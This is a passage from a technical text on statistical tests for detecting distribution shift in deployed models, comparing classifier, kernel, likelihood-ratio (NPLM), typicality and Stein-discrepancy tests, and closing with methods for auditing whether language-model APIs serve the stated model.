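Kübler and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2022 with newer tests:

| Test | 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
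|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML scores, on raw pixels | 46 | 67 | 87 |
| AutoML accuracy, on raw pixels | 43 | 59 | 86 |
| AutoML scores, on class probabilities | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| MMDAgg | 43 | 58 | 79 |
| Deep kernel | 36 | 56 | 65 |

The AutoML accuracy test most closely resembles the original domain classifier, but it detected about twice as many shifts with 100 images. Much of the domain classifier's poor result therefore came from the model that Rabanser and colleagues trained. With 10,000 images, learning from raw pixels worked better than starting from class probabilities, because the image classifier's outputs hardly change under weak noise, which is useful for classification but makes such shifts harder to detect.

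The ranking was different on 21 tabular datasets with 1,000 observations. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt found that tests on the raw features gave the right answer 69% of the time, the domain classifier 66% and tests on class probabilities 54%. The domain classifier always detected weak noise but never detected the removal of part of the largest class, which tests on class probabilities detected 23% of the time.

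Arnal and colleagues applied a shift test to class probabilities on five image datasets with noise, blur and geometric changes. On average, the test detected the shift 24.7% of the time with 100 images and 59.2% with 1,000. The same test on their inner-layer representation averaged 40.7% and 80.4%. The differences were largest for blur. When strong blur affected half of a batch of 100 digits, the inner-layer test detected it 92% of the time and the test on class probabilities 5%.

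Pullu and colleagues reproduced three of the original tests: per-feature tests on raw pixels, per-feature tests on random projections, and the kernel test. For each test, their detection rates differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. The largest gaps, about 14 points, were for random projections at 10 and 1,000 images, and the gap at 1,000 remains partly unexplained. They didn't rerun the tests on class probabilities or the domain classifier, so their work supports the original measurements for the three tests but doesn't confirm the overall ranking.

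The averages conceal large differences between datasets. With 1,000 images, all three tests detected the combined shifts every time on MNIST but about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10. Adversarial changes were the hardest to detect. On CIFAR-10, the kernel test detected them 7% of the time and the per-feature tests never did, because these changes barely alter the distribution of any single pixel.

The exact kernel test was reproduced faithfully on images, but on the online shop's data it flagged 98% of the batches that had no added shift. Pullu and colleagues suspect that this happened because they estimated the bandwidth separately for each batch and used a fixed threshold, but they haven't confirmed it.

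### Losing power in high dimension

Reddi and colleagues show that kernel tests can lose power in high dimension, despite their reputation for working well there. That reputation rests partly on the fact that the error in estimating MMD² doesn't grow with the number of features. But the true MMD² can shrink as features are added, so an equally accurate estimate may no longer be enough to distinguish it from zero.

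They also argue that some earlier experiments made the problem easier as the dimension grew. For example, if p and q are normal distributions that differ only by a mean shift of 1 in every coordinate, each added coordinate provides more evidence of the difference. They propose a fairer comparison that keeps the KL divergence between p and q constant, for example by shifting only the first coordinate. In their simulations of such shifts, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried.

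A rough calculation explains the fall. With a wide kernel, the test in effect measures the squared distance between the two sample averages. The shifted coordinate adds 1 to this distance, while random variation in all d coordinates adds noise. With 100 observations on each side and standard normal data, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02√(2d):

| Dimension d | Noise | Approximate power |
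|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | over 99% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 30% |

To keep the same power, the sample size has to grow roughly with √d.

Per-feature tests are better than kernel tests at detecting a large change in a few features, but worse at detecting a small change in many. In 1,000 dimensions, testing each coordinate's average with a Bonferroni correction would detect the shift in one coordinate over 99% of the time, because that coordinate stands out clearly. If the same total shift were spread evenly over all 1,000 coordinates, the per-feature tests would detect it only about 7% of the time, while the kernel test would still detect it 30% of the time.

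### Choosing a test

A batch of 100 or fewer observations is usually too small to set aside half for training. Per-feature tests on a short representation, such as class probabilities or an inner layer, are a good default. A kernel test on the same representation can also detect changes in how the features relate to each other. With 1,000 observations or more, a classifier test becomes competitive, preferably using the classifier's scores rather than its accuracy. With 10,000, AutoML on raw inputs had the highest average detection rate in the image experiments.

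A Gaussian kernel on the raw data is a poor choice for inputs with hundreds of features or more, unless the expected shift affects many of those features. The team can first reduce the inputs to fewer dimensions or, with enough data, let a classifier learn which features matter. It also helps to use any specific knowledge of how the samples could differ. For example, Kübler and colleagues recommend a classic t-test over their own method for a single, normally distributed measurement that can differ only in its mean.

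The choice of test may depend on whether the team needs to explain the shift. Per-feature tests show which features changed, which is useful for a table whose columns have clear meanings. For images, a classifier can rank the inputs by how confidently it assigns them to the batch. Rabanser and colleagues found the rotated 6s in MNIST by looking at the top-ranked images. However, the team has to train a new classifier for every batch.

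A team should choose its test before the batch arrives. If it runs several, the Bonferroni correction applies to them as well.

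## Testing a small batch against a large reference sample

Most of the kernel and classifier tests above would give the same result if the two samples were swapped. A monitoring team, however, usually has a small batch and a large reference sample from a distribution p that it can't write down. Particle physicists developed the New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM) for this situation. It tests collision data against current theory without requiring them to specify in advance what a new particle would look like.

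### How the test works

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test when p and q are both known uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the batch is under each distribution. NPLM estimates the unknown q from the batch in four steps.

**1. Describe the alternatives.** The test writes every candidate for q as a distortion of p:

q(x) = p(x) exp f(x)

An input x is as common as before where f(x) = 0 and twice as common where f(x) = log 2. The test learns only f, so it doesn't need a formula for p. The function f can be a small neural network or a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps centred on some of the observations.

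**2. Fit f.** The tester trains f as a classifier that separates the batch from the reference sample, by minimising

sum over batch of log(1 + exp(−f(x))) + (m/n) × sum over reference of log(1 + exp f(x))

The weight m/n makes the two samples count equally. On average, the contribution of an input x to this loss is proportional to

q(x) log(1 + exp(−f(x))) + p(x) log(1 + exp f(x))

which is smallest when f(x) = log[q(x)/p(x)], the quantity the test needs. Without the weight, a reference sample five times the size of the batch would lower f by log 5 everywhere.

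**3. Compute the statistic.** For a batch of fixed size, it is twice the estimated log-likelihood ratio:

t = 2 × sum over batch of f(x)

In the earlier example, class A's share rises from an exact 20% to 23% in a batch of 1,000. The best f is log(0.23/0.20) = 0.140 for class A and log(0.77/0.80) = −0.038 for everything else. With 230 inputs in class A and 770 outside it, t is 5.4, close to the 5.6 from Pearson's chi-squared test. In collision data, the number of events is also random, so physicists add a term for it.

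**4. The p-value.** The tester draws an artificial batch of m observations from p, none of them in the reference sample, trains a new f on it and computes t. The tester repeats this many times. The p-value is the proportion of artificial batches whose t is at least as large as the real batch's.

NPLM trains f on the same batch that it then scores, so f also fits the accidental features of the batch, which makes t large even when q = p. The test is still valid because NPLM trains and scores f on each artificial batch in the same way.

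### Fresh batches or shuffled labels

A permutation test could also calibrate t. It requires no spare reference data, and it controls the false alarm rate at any sample size if the observations are exchangeable and the tester fixes all settings in advance. Calibrating with fresh batches requires far more data, and the number of batches limits how accurately they estimate the null distribution.

The advantage of fresh batches is speed. Shuffling the labels changes the training data, so the tester has to retrain f for each shuffle and repeat the whole process for every new batch. With 300 shuffles, each batch takes 301 training runs. Calibrating on 300 fresh batches takes 300 runs once, and each new batch of the same size then takes only one.

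The two methods also build their null distributions from different data. When n = 5m, about a sixth of each shuffled batch comes from the batch being tested, whereas an artificial batch contains only reference data. The artificial batches must therefore resemble normal deployment batches in everything that affects t. For instance, if real batches contain several scans per patient, the team should draw each patient's scans together instead of drawing scans individually.

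### Too few alternatives, or too many

The power of the test depends on which functions f can represent. Grosso and colleagues illustrate this with batches of 50 points and a Gaussian reference distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One batch came from an equal mixture of two Gaussians, one with mean 0 and variance 1.2 and the other with mean 0.83 and variance 0.5. When the alternatives were single Gaussians, the best fit almost coincided with the reference, and the p-value was 0.68. When the alternatives were mixtures of two Gaussians, the p-value fell to 0.05.

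Mixtures of 15 Gaussians missed the shift again. Such a mixture has 44 adjustable parameters, nearly one for each point, so it closely fits any batch, including artificial batches drawn from p. A large t is therefore not unusual even without a shift. Because the test is calibrated on these artificial batches, overfitting leads to missed shifts rather than false alarms.

A rough calculation shows the cost of unneeded flexibility. Suppose that t follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per adjustable number, and that a shift raises its average by 10:

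| Adjustable numbers | Threshold at the 0.05 level | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (one Gaussian) | 6.0 | 82% |
| 5 (two Gaussians) | 11.1 | 68% |
| 44 (15 Gaussians) | 60.5 | 27% |

The extra flexibility pays off only if it lets f capture much more of the shift.

The p-values of 0.68 and 0.05 come from a single batch, which seems to have been unusual. With 50 points, the mixture's mean of about 0.42 is almost three standard errors from 0, so the single-Gaussian test should detect this shift in roughly three batches out of four. A cleaner example is an equal mixture of Gaussians centred at −0.8 and 0.8, each with variance 0.36. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, so the single-Gaussian test has no useful power against it at any batch size.

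### Why no test has power against everything

Janssen (2000), in *Global power functions of goodness of fit tests*, proved that every test faces this kind of trade-off. The theorem considers shifts in unrelated (mathematically, orthogonal) directions, such as ripples of different frequencies in a density. For any test with false alarm rate α,

sum over directions of (power − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1)

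where K is the strength of the shifts relative to the sampling noise. At α = 0.05, a one-sided test designed for one particular shift has 80% power when K is about 2.5, and the right-hand side is then about 23. A single test can therefore have 80% power against at most 40 of these directions. Over 10,000 directions, its average power can't exceed 10%.

The bound is the same at every sample size, but a fixed shift has a larger K in a larger batch. This is why the theorem doesn't contradict the fact that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test will detect any fixed change in a continuous distribution if the batch is large enough. The theorem limits what a test can do with shifts that are only just detectable. Janssen assumes that the tester knows p. A tester with only a reference sample can't do better, because anyone who knew p could generate one.

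Janssen recommends that statisticians find out which alternatives their tests are most sensitive to. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, is most sensitive to changes in the median. Amram and colleagues explain that when f is a sum of Gaussian bumps, narrow bumps make the test more sensitive to sharp peaks, and wide bumps make it more sensitive to broad distortions. Combining tests with several widths makes the sensitivity more even but generally reduces power somewhat against any particular shift.

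### Comparison with classifier tests

Grosso and colleagues compared NPLM, which some of them had helped develop, with the accuracy-based classifier test of Lopez-Paz and Oquab. In the first comparison, the reference was a standard Gaussian and the batch came from a Student-t distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. Batches had 100 to 2,000 points.

Plain accuracy is misleading when the samples differ in size. If the reference sample is five times as large as the batch, a classifier that labels every input as reference is right five times out of six. The researchers therefore weighted the training loss and used balanced accuracy. This is the average of the accuracy on reference inputs and the accuracy on batch inputs, so that classifier would score 50%.

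Increasing the reference sample from m to 5m made the classifier test more powerful, but the gain levels off beyond 5m. Switching to NPLM at the same sample sizes increased power more than enlarging the reference sample did.

The difference was greatest when the shift added only a few observations in a sparse region. In one benchmark, about 2,000 events follow an exponential distribution, and the shift adds about ten events in a narrow peak far out in the tail. The batch then has about twelve events in that region, compared with about two expected from the reference. The classifier test did no better than chance at detecting this shift. Even if a classifier identifies all ten extra events, that adds only ten correct answers, while random guessing on the other 2,000 makes the total vary by about 22.

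NPLM gives more weight to the most surprising events. At the centre of the peak, the batch has about 8.5 times the expected density, so f is about 2.1 and each event there adds about 4.3 to t. Events in unaffected regions add almost nothing. The median p-value was about 0.006. A test designed for this exact peak would reach about 0.000001, so searching without knowing the shift still loses a lot of sensitivity.

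NPLM also benefits from using the whole batch for both training and scoring. Training f on half the batch and scoring the other half reduced power to about the level reached by discarding half the batch. With all the data, a network with 96 parameters gives a t of about 96 when there is no shift. A real shift raises t by an amount that depends on how many observations the test scores, and splitting the batch halves that number. The split version still beat the accuracy test, so the likelihood ratio itself accounts for part of NPLM's advantage.

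These results need some caution because the researchers were testing their own method against others and took most of the benchmarks from earlier work on it. They acknowledge that other benchmarks could change the ranking. The ranking did change on one of theirs, which used batches of 250 events from a muon detector. There, accuracy and similar measures worked better as the statistic than the likelihood ratio did. The researchers suggest that such small batches may not allow an accurate estimate of the ratio. Many deployment batches are no larger, so NPLM may not be the better choice for them.

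### Avoiding both splitting and artificial batches

NPLM's developers often adjust the limits on the network's weights until t follows a chi-squared distribution on reference data. Lei (2026) objects in *Neural-network-powered new-physics searches by predictive goodness of fit* that the same setting then controls both which shifts the network can fit and whether the chi-squared p-values are correct. In a five-dimensional example, changing the second digit of this setting noticeably altered the distribution of t. The objection is serious for p-values computed from the chi-squared formula, but not for those computed directly from artificial batches.

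Lei proposes a test that needs no artificial batches. It divides the data into ten parts and scores each part with an f fitted on the other nine. Every observation is used for both fitting and scoring, but no f scores the data it was trained on. The test subtracts the score expected under p and divides by an estimated standard error, which gives a z-value.

The standard error includes the sampling error in the reference. Lei estimates that leaving it out when n = 5m would raise a nominal 5% false alarm rate to about 7%, in line with the calculation for a reference wrongly treated as exact. The standard error also includes a term for the randomness of the fits, because f is only noise when there is no shift to learn. Without that term, the test with a neural network gave false alarms at 1.5 to 2 times the intended rate. With it, the rates in one-dimensional simulations were between 3% and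 7%, with 400 data sets per setting. No theorem yet covers the case where the term is needed.

In the five-dimensional benchmark, Lei's network was less sensitive than NPLM to a narrow peak but more sensitive to a broad distortion. The method mainly suits teams that have a few thousand reference observations and can't spare hundreds of thousands for calibration.

### Monitoring muon chambers

The muon-detector study by Grosso and colleagues is closer to model monitoring than a search for new particles is, because its reference consists of recorded data instead of simulations. The detector is a stack of gas-filled tubes that register passing muons, charged particles produced by cosmic rays. Besides the roughly 300,000 normal events mentioned earlier, the team recorded about 10,000 events under each of several deliberate faults. They lowered the voltage of the strips that shape the electric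 field to 75%, 50% and 25% of its normal value. Separately, they lowered the threshold for discarding weak signals as noise to the same percentages.

Each event had five features: four times at which the signal reached a wire, and the angle of the track. The kernel version of NPLM compared each batch with 2,000 reference events. The table gives the median p-values:

| Fault | 250 events | 500 events | 1,000 events |
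|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage at 75% | 0.0034 | 0.000001 | below 10^-7 |
| Voltage at 50% | 0.029 | 0.0003 | below 10^-7 |
| Voltage at 25% | 0.14 | 0.0019 | below 10^-7 |
| Noise threshold at 75%, 50% or 25% | below 10^-6 | below 10^-7 | below 10^-7 |

The largest drop in voltage was the hardest to detect, and with 250 events a test at the 0.05 level would miss it more than half the time. The smallest p-values are extrapolated from a chi-squared curve fitted to the artificial batches. The 300 artificial batches support p-values only down to about 1/300, which is enough to reject at the usual levels but not to distinguish a p-value of one in a million from one in ten thousand.

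Separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the five features did far worse. With 500 events, their median p-values for the voltage faults ranged from 0.13 to 0.50. Like the sensor fault described earlier, these faults mostly changed how the features varied together.

The team then added a sixth feature, the number of signals recorded around the time of each muon, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on that feature alone identified the faults. They had left it out at first because, in a collider, this number also depends on beam intensity, so a change would not necessarily indicate a fault. A deployed model may have similar features, such as the number of requests per hour, which are easy to test but change for harmless reasons.

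One test took about half a second on a single graphics processor, excluding calibration. This is fast enough for the collider experiment the team had in mind, which takes about ten seconds to collect a batch.

Grosso, Letizia and colleagues (2023), in *A fast and flexible machine learning approach to data quality monitoring*, used the same detector with a larger reference sample of 10,000 events and batches of 1,000, which took about ten minutes to record. They tested ten batches for each of four faults and missed none. Ten batches per fault are too few to measure a low miss rate, but with five features, even the least abnormal batch had a p-value of about 10^-11, again from a fitted chi-squared curve.

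The fitted f can also help explain a rejection. Weighting each reference event by exp f(x) makes the reference sample resemble the batch. The team can then plot any feature, including one that was not an input to the test, with and without the weights. Differences between the two plots show where f has detected a change.

### Checking the test before relying on it

Amram and colleagues recommend checking how a test behaves when the null hypothesis is true, which a team can do by running the whole procedure on normal batches that it did not use for calibration. A test at the 0.05 level should reject about 5% of these batches, and the p-values should be uniform, with about a tenth below 0.1 and a fifth below 0.2. A permutation test has these properties in theory, but the check can still reveal programming errors. The check is essential when the p-values come from an approximate formula, when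 the team combines several tests, or when observations depend on one another, as in a time series.

The number of batches also matters. Lei points out that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for uniformity on 100 data sets provides very little information about the smallest p-values, which lead to rejections. Counting rejections directly is better. With 400 normal batches, the estimate of a 5% false alarm rate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so the check would detect a true rate of 10% but not 6%.

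Amram and colleagues advise using the chi-squared fit for diagnosis and tuning, but taking the p-values from artificial batches. The team should choose the settings on reference data and then keep them fixed, because adjusting the width of the bumps after seeing a suspicious batch amounts to running several tests and reporting the most striking one.

To check power, the team can simulate shifts it considers plausible and compare the general test with a test designed for each shift. If the specialised test detects a shift easily and the general test almost never does, the team can run both and correct for running two tests. Running both is a sensible precaution against any known danger, such as a planned change of scanner, because by Janssen's theorem the general test will be weak against some shifts.

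None of these checks can show that the reference data still represent normal operation. If the reference data contain no weekend traffic, the artificial batches contain none either. The test will then pass every check but reject the first Saturday batch, even if the model handles that batch well.

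## Testing a batch against a fitted density model

The tests in the last two sections compare a batch with reference data. A team can instead train a generative model that gives a probability density p̂(x) for any input x, and compare the batch with the model. A goodness-of-fit test against p̂ needs no reference sample, but p̂ is only an estimate of p, so a large enough batch will reveal the difference between them even if q = p. The usual fix for this problem requires a reference sample.

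### Why low likelihood is not enough

The obvious test, flagging inputs to which the model assigns a low density, fails in some surprisingly easy cases. When the generative model Glow is trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs, it assigns higher densities to pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to its own training photographs. Models trained on pictures of clothing do the same with handwritten digits. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) note in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that flagging low densities works worse than random guessing on these pairs.

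One possible reason is that p rarely produces the inputs with the highest density. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only about 10^-46. Almost every observed sequence has roughly 100 tails, because far more sequences have about that many tails. Anyone who saw 1,000 heads in a row would conclude that the coin had changed, even though that sequence has the highest likelihood.

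The same thing happens with a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Its log density at x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, so the density is highest at the centre. But the squared length of a sample is the sum of 3,072 squared normal values, which has a mean of 3,072 and a standard deviation of about 78. Samples lie about 55 from the centre, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The density at the centre is about e^1,536 times the density at a typical sample, yet the probability of a sample within 50 of the centre is less than one in a trillion, because that region has so little volume. If the centre is a plain grey image, the distribution will in practice never produce an image close to it.

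Information theory has a name for what p does produce. The surprisal of an input is −log p(x), and the entropy H(p) is the average surprisal of draws from p. A batch is typical if its average surprisal is within some small ε of the entropy:

| (1/m) × sum over batch of −log p(x) − H(p) | ≤ ε

The typical set consists of all batches that meet this condition. For any fixed ε, it contains almost every batch from p once m is large. When ε is small, the batch of 1,000 heads is not in the set, because its average surprisal is 0.11 per toss and the coin's entropy is 0.33. For a single draw from the normal distribution, the condition becomes |‖x‖² − 3,072| ≤ 2ε, so the typical set is a thin shell around the centre.

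### The typicality test

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) turned this definition into a test:

1. Train a generative model.
2. Estimate its entropy as the average of −log p̂(x) over the training data.
3. Draw 50 batches of size m, with replacement, from 5,000 held-out images. Compute how far each batch's average surprisal is from the estimated entropy, and take the 99th percentile of these distances as the threshold.
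4. Reject a new batch if its average surprisal is further than this from the estimated entropy, in either direction.

The first three steps happen before deployment. After that, the test needs only one density calculation per input.

The entropy can also be estimated from the model's own samples, which are in unlimited supply, but Nalisnick and colleagues found that this worked much worse than using training images. They trained Glow on pictures of clothing and tested batches of 25 letters from a dataset called NotMNIST. The test rejected every batch when the entropy was estimated from training images, and none when it was estimated from the model's samples. They attribute this mainly to the samples, whose densities were more spread out. The model had not learned p accurately enough for its samples to stand in for real images.

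### Results from 2019

The table gives the percentage of batches that the typicality test rejected with Glow.

| Training data | Batch | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, held out | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |

Ten images were enough to detect house numbers that the low-density rule would have accepted. CIFAR-100 is a harder case because, like CIFAR-10, it consists of small everyday photographs. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. The test did worse still with Glow trained on celebrity faces. The average surprisal of the CIFAR photographs was closer to the estimated entropy than that of held-out faces, so no threshold could reject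 the photographs and accept the faces.

Results also depended on the model. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the probabilities. Nalisnick and colleagues trained it on clothing and compared the typicality test with two kernel tests, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the kernelized Stein discrepancy (KSD). The percentages below are for batches of 25:

| Test | Clothing, held out | Digits | Letters |
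|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 5 | 100 | 1 |
| MMD | 6 | 59 | 100 |
| KSD | 5 | 70 | 99 |

The typicality test reduces each image to one number and uses only the average. PixelCNN gave letters almost exactly the same densities as clothing, so the test had almost no difference to detect. The kernel tests also used the model, but compared the gradients of its log density, which have one entry per pixel. Those gradients distinguished the letters well and the digits less well.

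All three tests had a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, but in this experiment they rejected 5% or 6% of ordinary batches. Part of the excess may come from setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of only 50 values. That percentile is close to the largest value, which a new batch from p exceeds about 2% of the time.

### Typical sets or modelling errors

Nalisnick and colleagues conjecture that house numbers lie in a region like the centre of the normal distribution, where the density is high but the total probability is tiny. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible because it would mean that the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 could produce a house number. No method could then separate the two datasets perfectly, and a wrong model could do better than the exact one. For example, a model whose density is proportional to p(x)/q(x) would rank inputs by the likelihood ratio, which is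 the best statistic for telling p from q.

They think the true density of a house number is more likely to be zero, since nobody would expect to find one in CIFAR-10 even with infinitely many samples. The high density is then an error in the fitted model. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* suggests how such an error could arise. Models like Glow learn the relationships between neighbouring pixels, which are much the same in most images, instead of what the training images show. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) defend the typical-set explanation in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They built another test on the same idea, and they take its success as a sign that a likelihood test can fail even when the model fits well.

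Even an exact model can give an atypical input a very high density, as the normal distribution shows, so a test should check for surprisals that are too low as well as too high. For these image datasets, though, a modelling error seems to explain the high density of house numbers better than this effect does.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, no matter how good the model is, any statistic that reduces an input to a single number has exactly the same distribution under p as under some other distribution. For example, if p is the 3,072-dimensional normal distribution, pointing all its samples in the same direction while keeping their lengths leaves their surprisals unchanged. The typicality test therefore has no power against this change at any batch size. A kernel test on the inputs would detect it easily, because the usual distance between two samples falls from 78 to about 1. Like a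 test on any other representation, a test on the surprisal can miss shifts that the representation does not capture, including some where the batch is drawn from only part of p.

### The kernelized Stein discrepancy

Some models give the density only up to a constant:

p̂(x) = g(x) / Z

Here g is easy to compute, but Z is the integral of g over all possible inputs, which is usually out of reach. A team then can't compute a surprisal, but it can compute the slope of the log density,

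s(x) = d/dx log p̂(x) = d/dx log g(x)

because log Z is a constant and its derivative is zero. Liu, Lee and Jordan (2016), in *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests*, and Chwialkowski, Strathmann and Gretton (2016), in *A Kernel Test of Goodness of Fit*, independently built a test that needs only this slope.

The test relies on Stein's identity. For any smooth function f that doesn't grow too fast, the average of

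s(x) f(x) + f′(x)

over draws from p̂ is zero. Multiplying this expression by p̂(x) gives the derivative of f(x) p̂(x), which integrates to zero because f(x) p̂(x) vanishes at both ends. If the data come from a different distribution, the average is nonzero for some f.

Suppose p̂ is the standard normal distribution in one dimension, so that s(x) = −x. With f(x) = 1, the expression is −x, which averages zero only if the data have mean 0. With f(x) = x, it is 1 − x², which averages zero only if the mean square is 1. Each f checks one property of the data. The KSD takes the largest violation over a whole class of smooth functions defined by a kernel k, much as the MMD takes the largest difference in means. Its square is the average, over pairs of draws from q, of

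u(x, x′) = s(x) s(x′) k + s(x) ∂k/∂x′ + s(x′) ∂k/∂x + ∂²k/∂x∂x′

Two of the three averages in the MMD formula involve p. Replacing the kernel with u makes both of them zero by Stein's identity, which leaves only the average over pairs within the batch, so the test needs no reference sample.

For the standard normal distribution and the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the formula simplifies to

u(x, x′) = (x x′ + 1 − 2(x − x′)²) exp(−(x − x′)²/2)

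The three pairs average −0.77 for a batch of −1, 0 and 1, and 1.03 for a batch of 1, 2 and 3. The expected value of this average is zero if the data come from p̂ and positive otherwise, so the second batch is more suspicious.

The null distribution usually has no simple formula. The textbook *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) approximates it with a bootstrap. In Liu, Lee and Jordan's version, the tester repeatedly gives the observations in the batch random weights and recomputes the statistic. The false alarm rate is correct only in the limit of large batches. Chwialkowski and colleagues use a different bootstrap that also works when the observations depend on one another.

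The KSD uses only the slope of log p̂, so it doesn't need Z, but it is also insensitive to changes in the proportions of well-separated clusters. Suppose p̂ has two such clusters, one for images from hospital A and one for images from hospital B. Near A's images, log p̂ is the log of A's share plus the log density of A's own images. The share is a constant, so it drops out of the slope just as Z does. If the mix changes from 50:50 to 25:75, the KSD hardly changes. A chi-squared test on the hospital names would detect the change with a few dozen images.

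In the 2019 experiments, the KSD also performed unevenly, detecting 99% of the batches of 25 letters with PixelCNN but none with Glow. Nalisnick and colleagues didn't run it on the larger colour images because computing the gradients took too long for routine monitoring.

### Rejections caused by the model

Every test that sets its threshold using p̂ tests the null hypothesis q = p̂. A fitted model is never exactly right, so this hypothesis is false even when no shift has occurred.

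Suppose a test compares the average of some feature in the batch with its average under the model, and the model's average is off by 0.05 standard deviations. If q = p, the expected z is 0.05√m. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the consequences are:

| Batch size m | Expected z | Batches rejected with no shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 7.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 99.9% |

The error in p̂ is too small to matter with 100 observations, but with 10,000 the test rejects almost every batch. The rejections are correct because q differs from p̂, but the team wanted to know whether q differs from p. An average estimated from 400 observations is typically off by this much, so treating a sample as exact causes the same problem. A density model can add errors that more training data won't remove, for example when it is the wrong kind of model.

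In *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, Liu and Briol (2024) prove that the standard KSD test is never robust to model errors of a fixed size. They relax the null hypothesis to allow any q within a KSD of θ from p̂, which only changes the test by subtracting θ from the statistic. They show how to choose θ so that the test tolerates, for example, a given proportion of outliers. For a neural network with errors of unknown size, the natural way to choose θ is to measure the KSD on held-out data.

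Other tests, such as those in *Composite Goodness-of-fit Tests with Kernels* (2021), check whether the data fit any member of a family of distributions. They allow for unknown parameters but don't suit monitoring, because a shifted batch can still fit the family. If the family is all normal distributions, the test should accept a normal batch whose mean has moved.

The simplest fix is to calibrate the test on held-out data from p. In the example above, the z-values of held-out batches of 10,000 centre on 5 instead of 0. If the team rejects only when z is below 3.04 or above 6.96, the false alarm rate is 5% again. The model's error no longer raises the false alarm rate, because it affects the held-out batches and the new batch equally.

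But the held-out data are a reference sample, so the test is now a two-sample test in which the model only turns each input into a number. The typicality test works this way, since its threshold comes from 5,000 held-out images. In the same experiments, an ordinary two-sample t-test on Glow's log densities performed almost identically. With batches of two images, it detected house numbers 44% of the time, compared with 42% for the typicality test.

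The usual limits on reference samples therefore apply, and the team has to allow for sampling error in both the held-out data and the batch.

The centre of the acceptance range should also come from held-out data. The typicality test measures distance from the average surprisal of the training images, which is usually lower than that of new images by some amount b because the model was fitted to the training images. Ordinary batches therefore lie about b above the centre, and the threshold must exceed b to accept them. If a shift lowers the average surprisal by up to 2b, the batch is no further from the centre than an ordinary one, so the test can't reliably detect the shift at any batch size. Images of house numbers also have lower surprisal than ordinary images, but the difference is large enough for the test to detect.

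A density model still has practical advantages. Once the threshold is set, the team can discard the reference images and store two numbers, and each test is very fast. But the team does need a reference sample to set that threshold.

### Checking which language model a service runs

For an open-weight language model, the released weights define the reference distribution p, so p̂ has no fitting error. Companies that sell access to such a model have a motive to serve a smaller or compressed one instead, because it costs less to run.

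Gao and colleagues used an MMD test to check such services. Their kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same token or character. With ten responses to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77% against compressed models (whose weights use fewer bits) and models with a hidden watermark. An audit cost less than a dollar. Running a model at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision is common practice, so the null hypothesis included both versions, and they flagged a service only if it differed from both.

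In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of requests. They send each of 100 prompts to the service once and use the released weights to generate 100 local responses to each prompt. They score each response by how far down its tokens fall in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. If the service runs the stated model, its response to a prompt is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local responses by score, so the 100 percentile ranks, one per prompt, should be uniform between 0 and 1. They check this with a goodness-of-fit test.

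With the same number of requests, the rank test usually had more power than the MMD test, especially when only some of the responses came from a substitute. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of two of the three models. The MMD test compares strings, so it is sensitive to formatting. It rejected a commercial service for the model Mistral every time because the service left out the space at the start of each response, while the rank test rejected it 19% of the time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test rejected 21% of the time.

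Honest services also differ in ways that affect every response. They choose their own temperature (a setting for how random the choice of words is), add instructions of their own, or penalise repetition, usually without saying so. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore test whether the service matches any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. Their statistic is a form of typicality. At each position in a response, the model gives the probability of every possible next token, so the expected surprisal there is exact. For each response they compute

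z = (total surprisal − total expected surprisal) / standard deviation

They then choose the temperature at which the z-values of the whole batch centre on zero, which corrects for most of the differences between honest services, and count the responses with z above 3. A normal distribution would give 0.3 such responses in 200 on average. The thresholds for this count had to cover every legitimate configuration and were between 5 and 8.

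The test needs 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents. On 26 honest services, the false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a tenth of the responses came from a substitute, the power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the two earlier tests, calibrated on the same configurations, had no power against the main substitutes in the short-response settings. This doesn't contradict their original results, which were for a narrower null hypothesis and often for larger substitutions.

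The test's results depend heavily on which configurations are listed as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the list, the test falsely flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits. But a wide list can make a close substitute hard to detect. On long responses, the test almost never detected the previous release of the same model when that release ran on the developer's platform, even with 400 requests.

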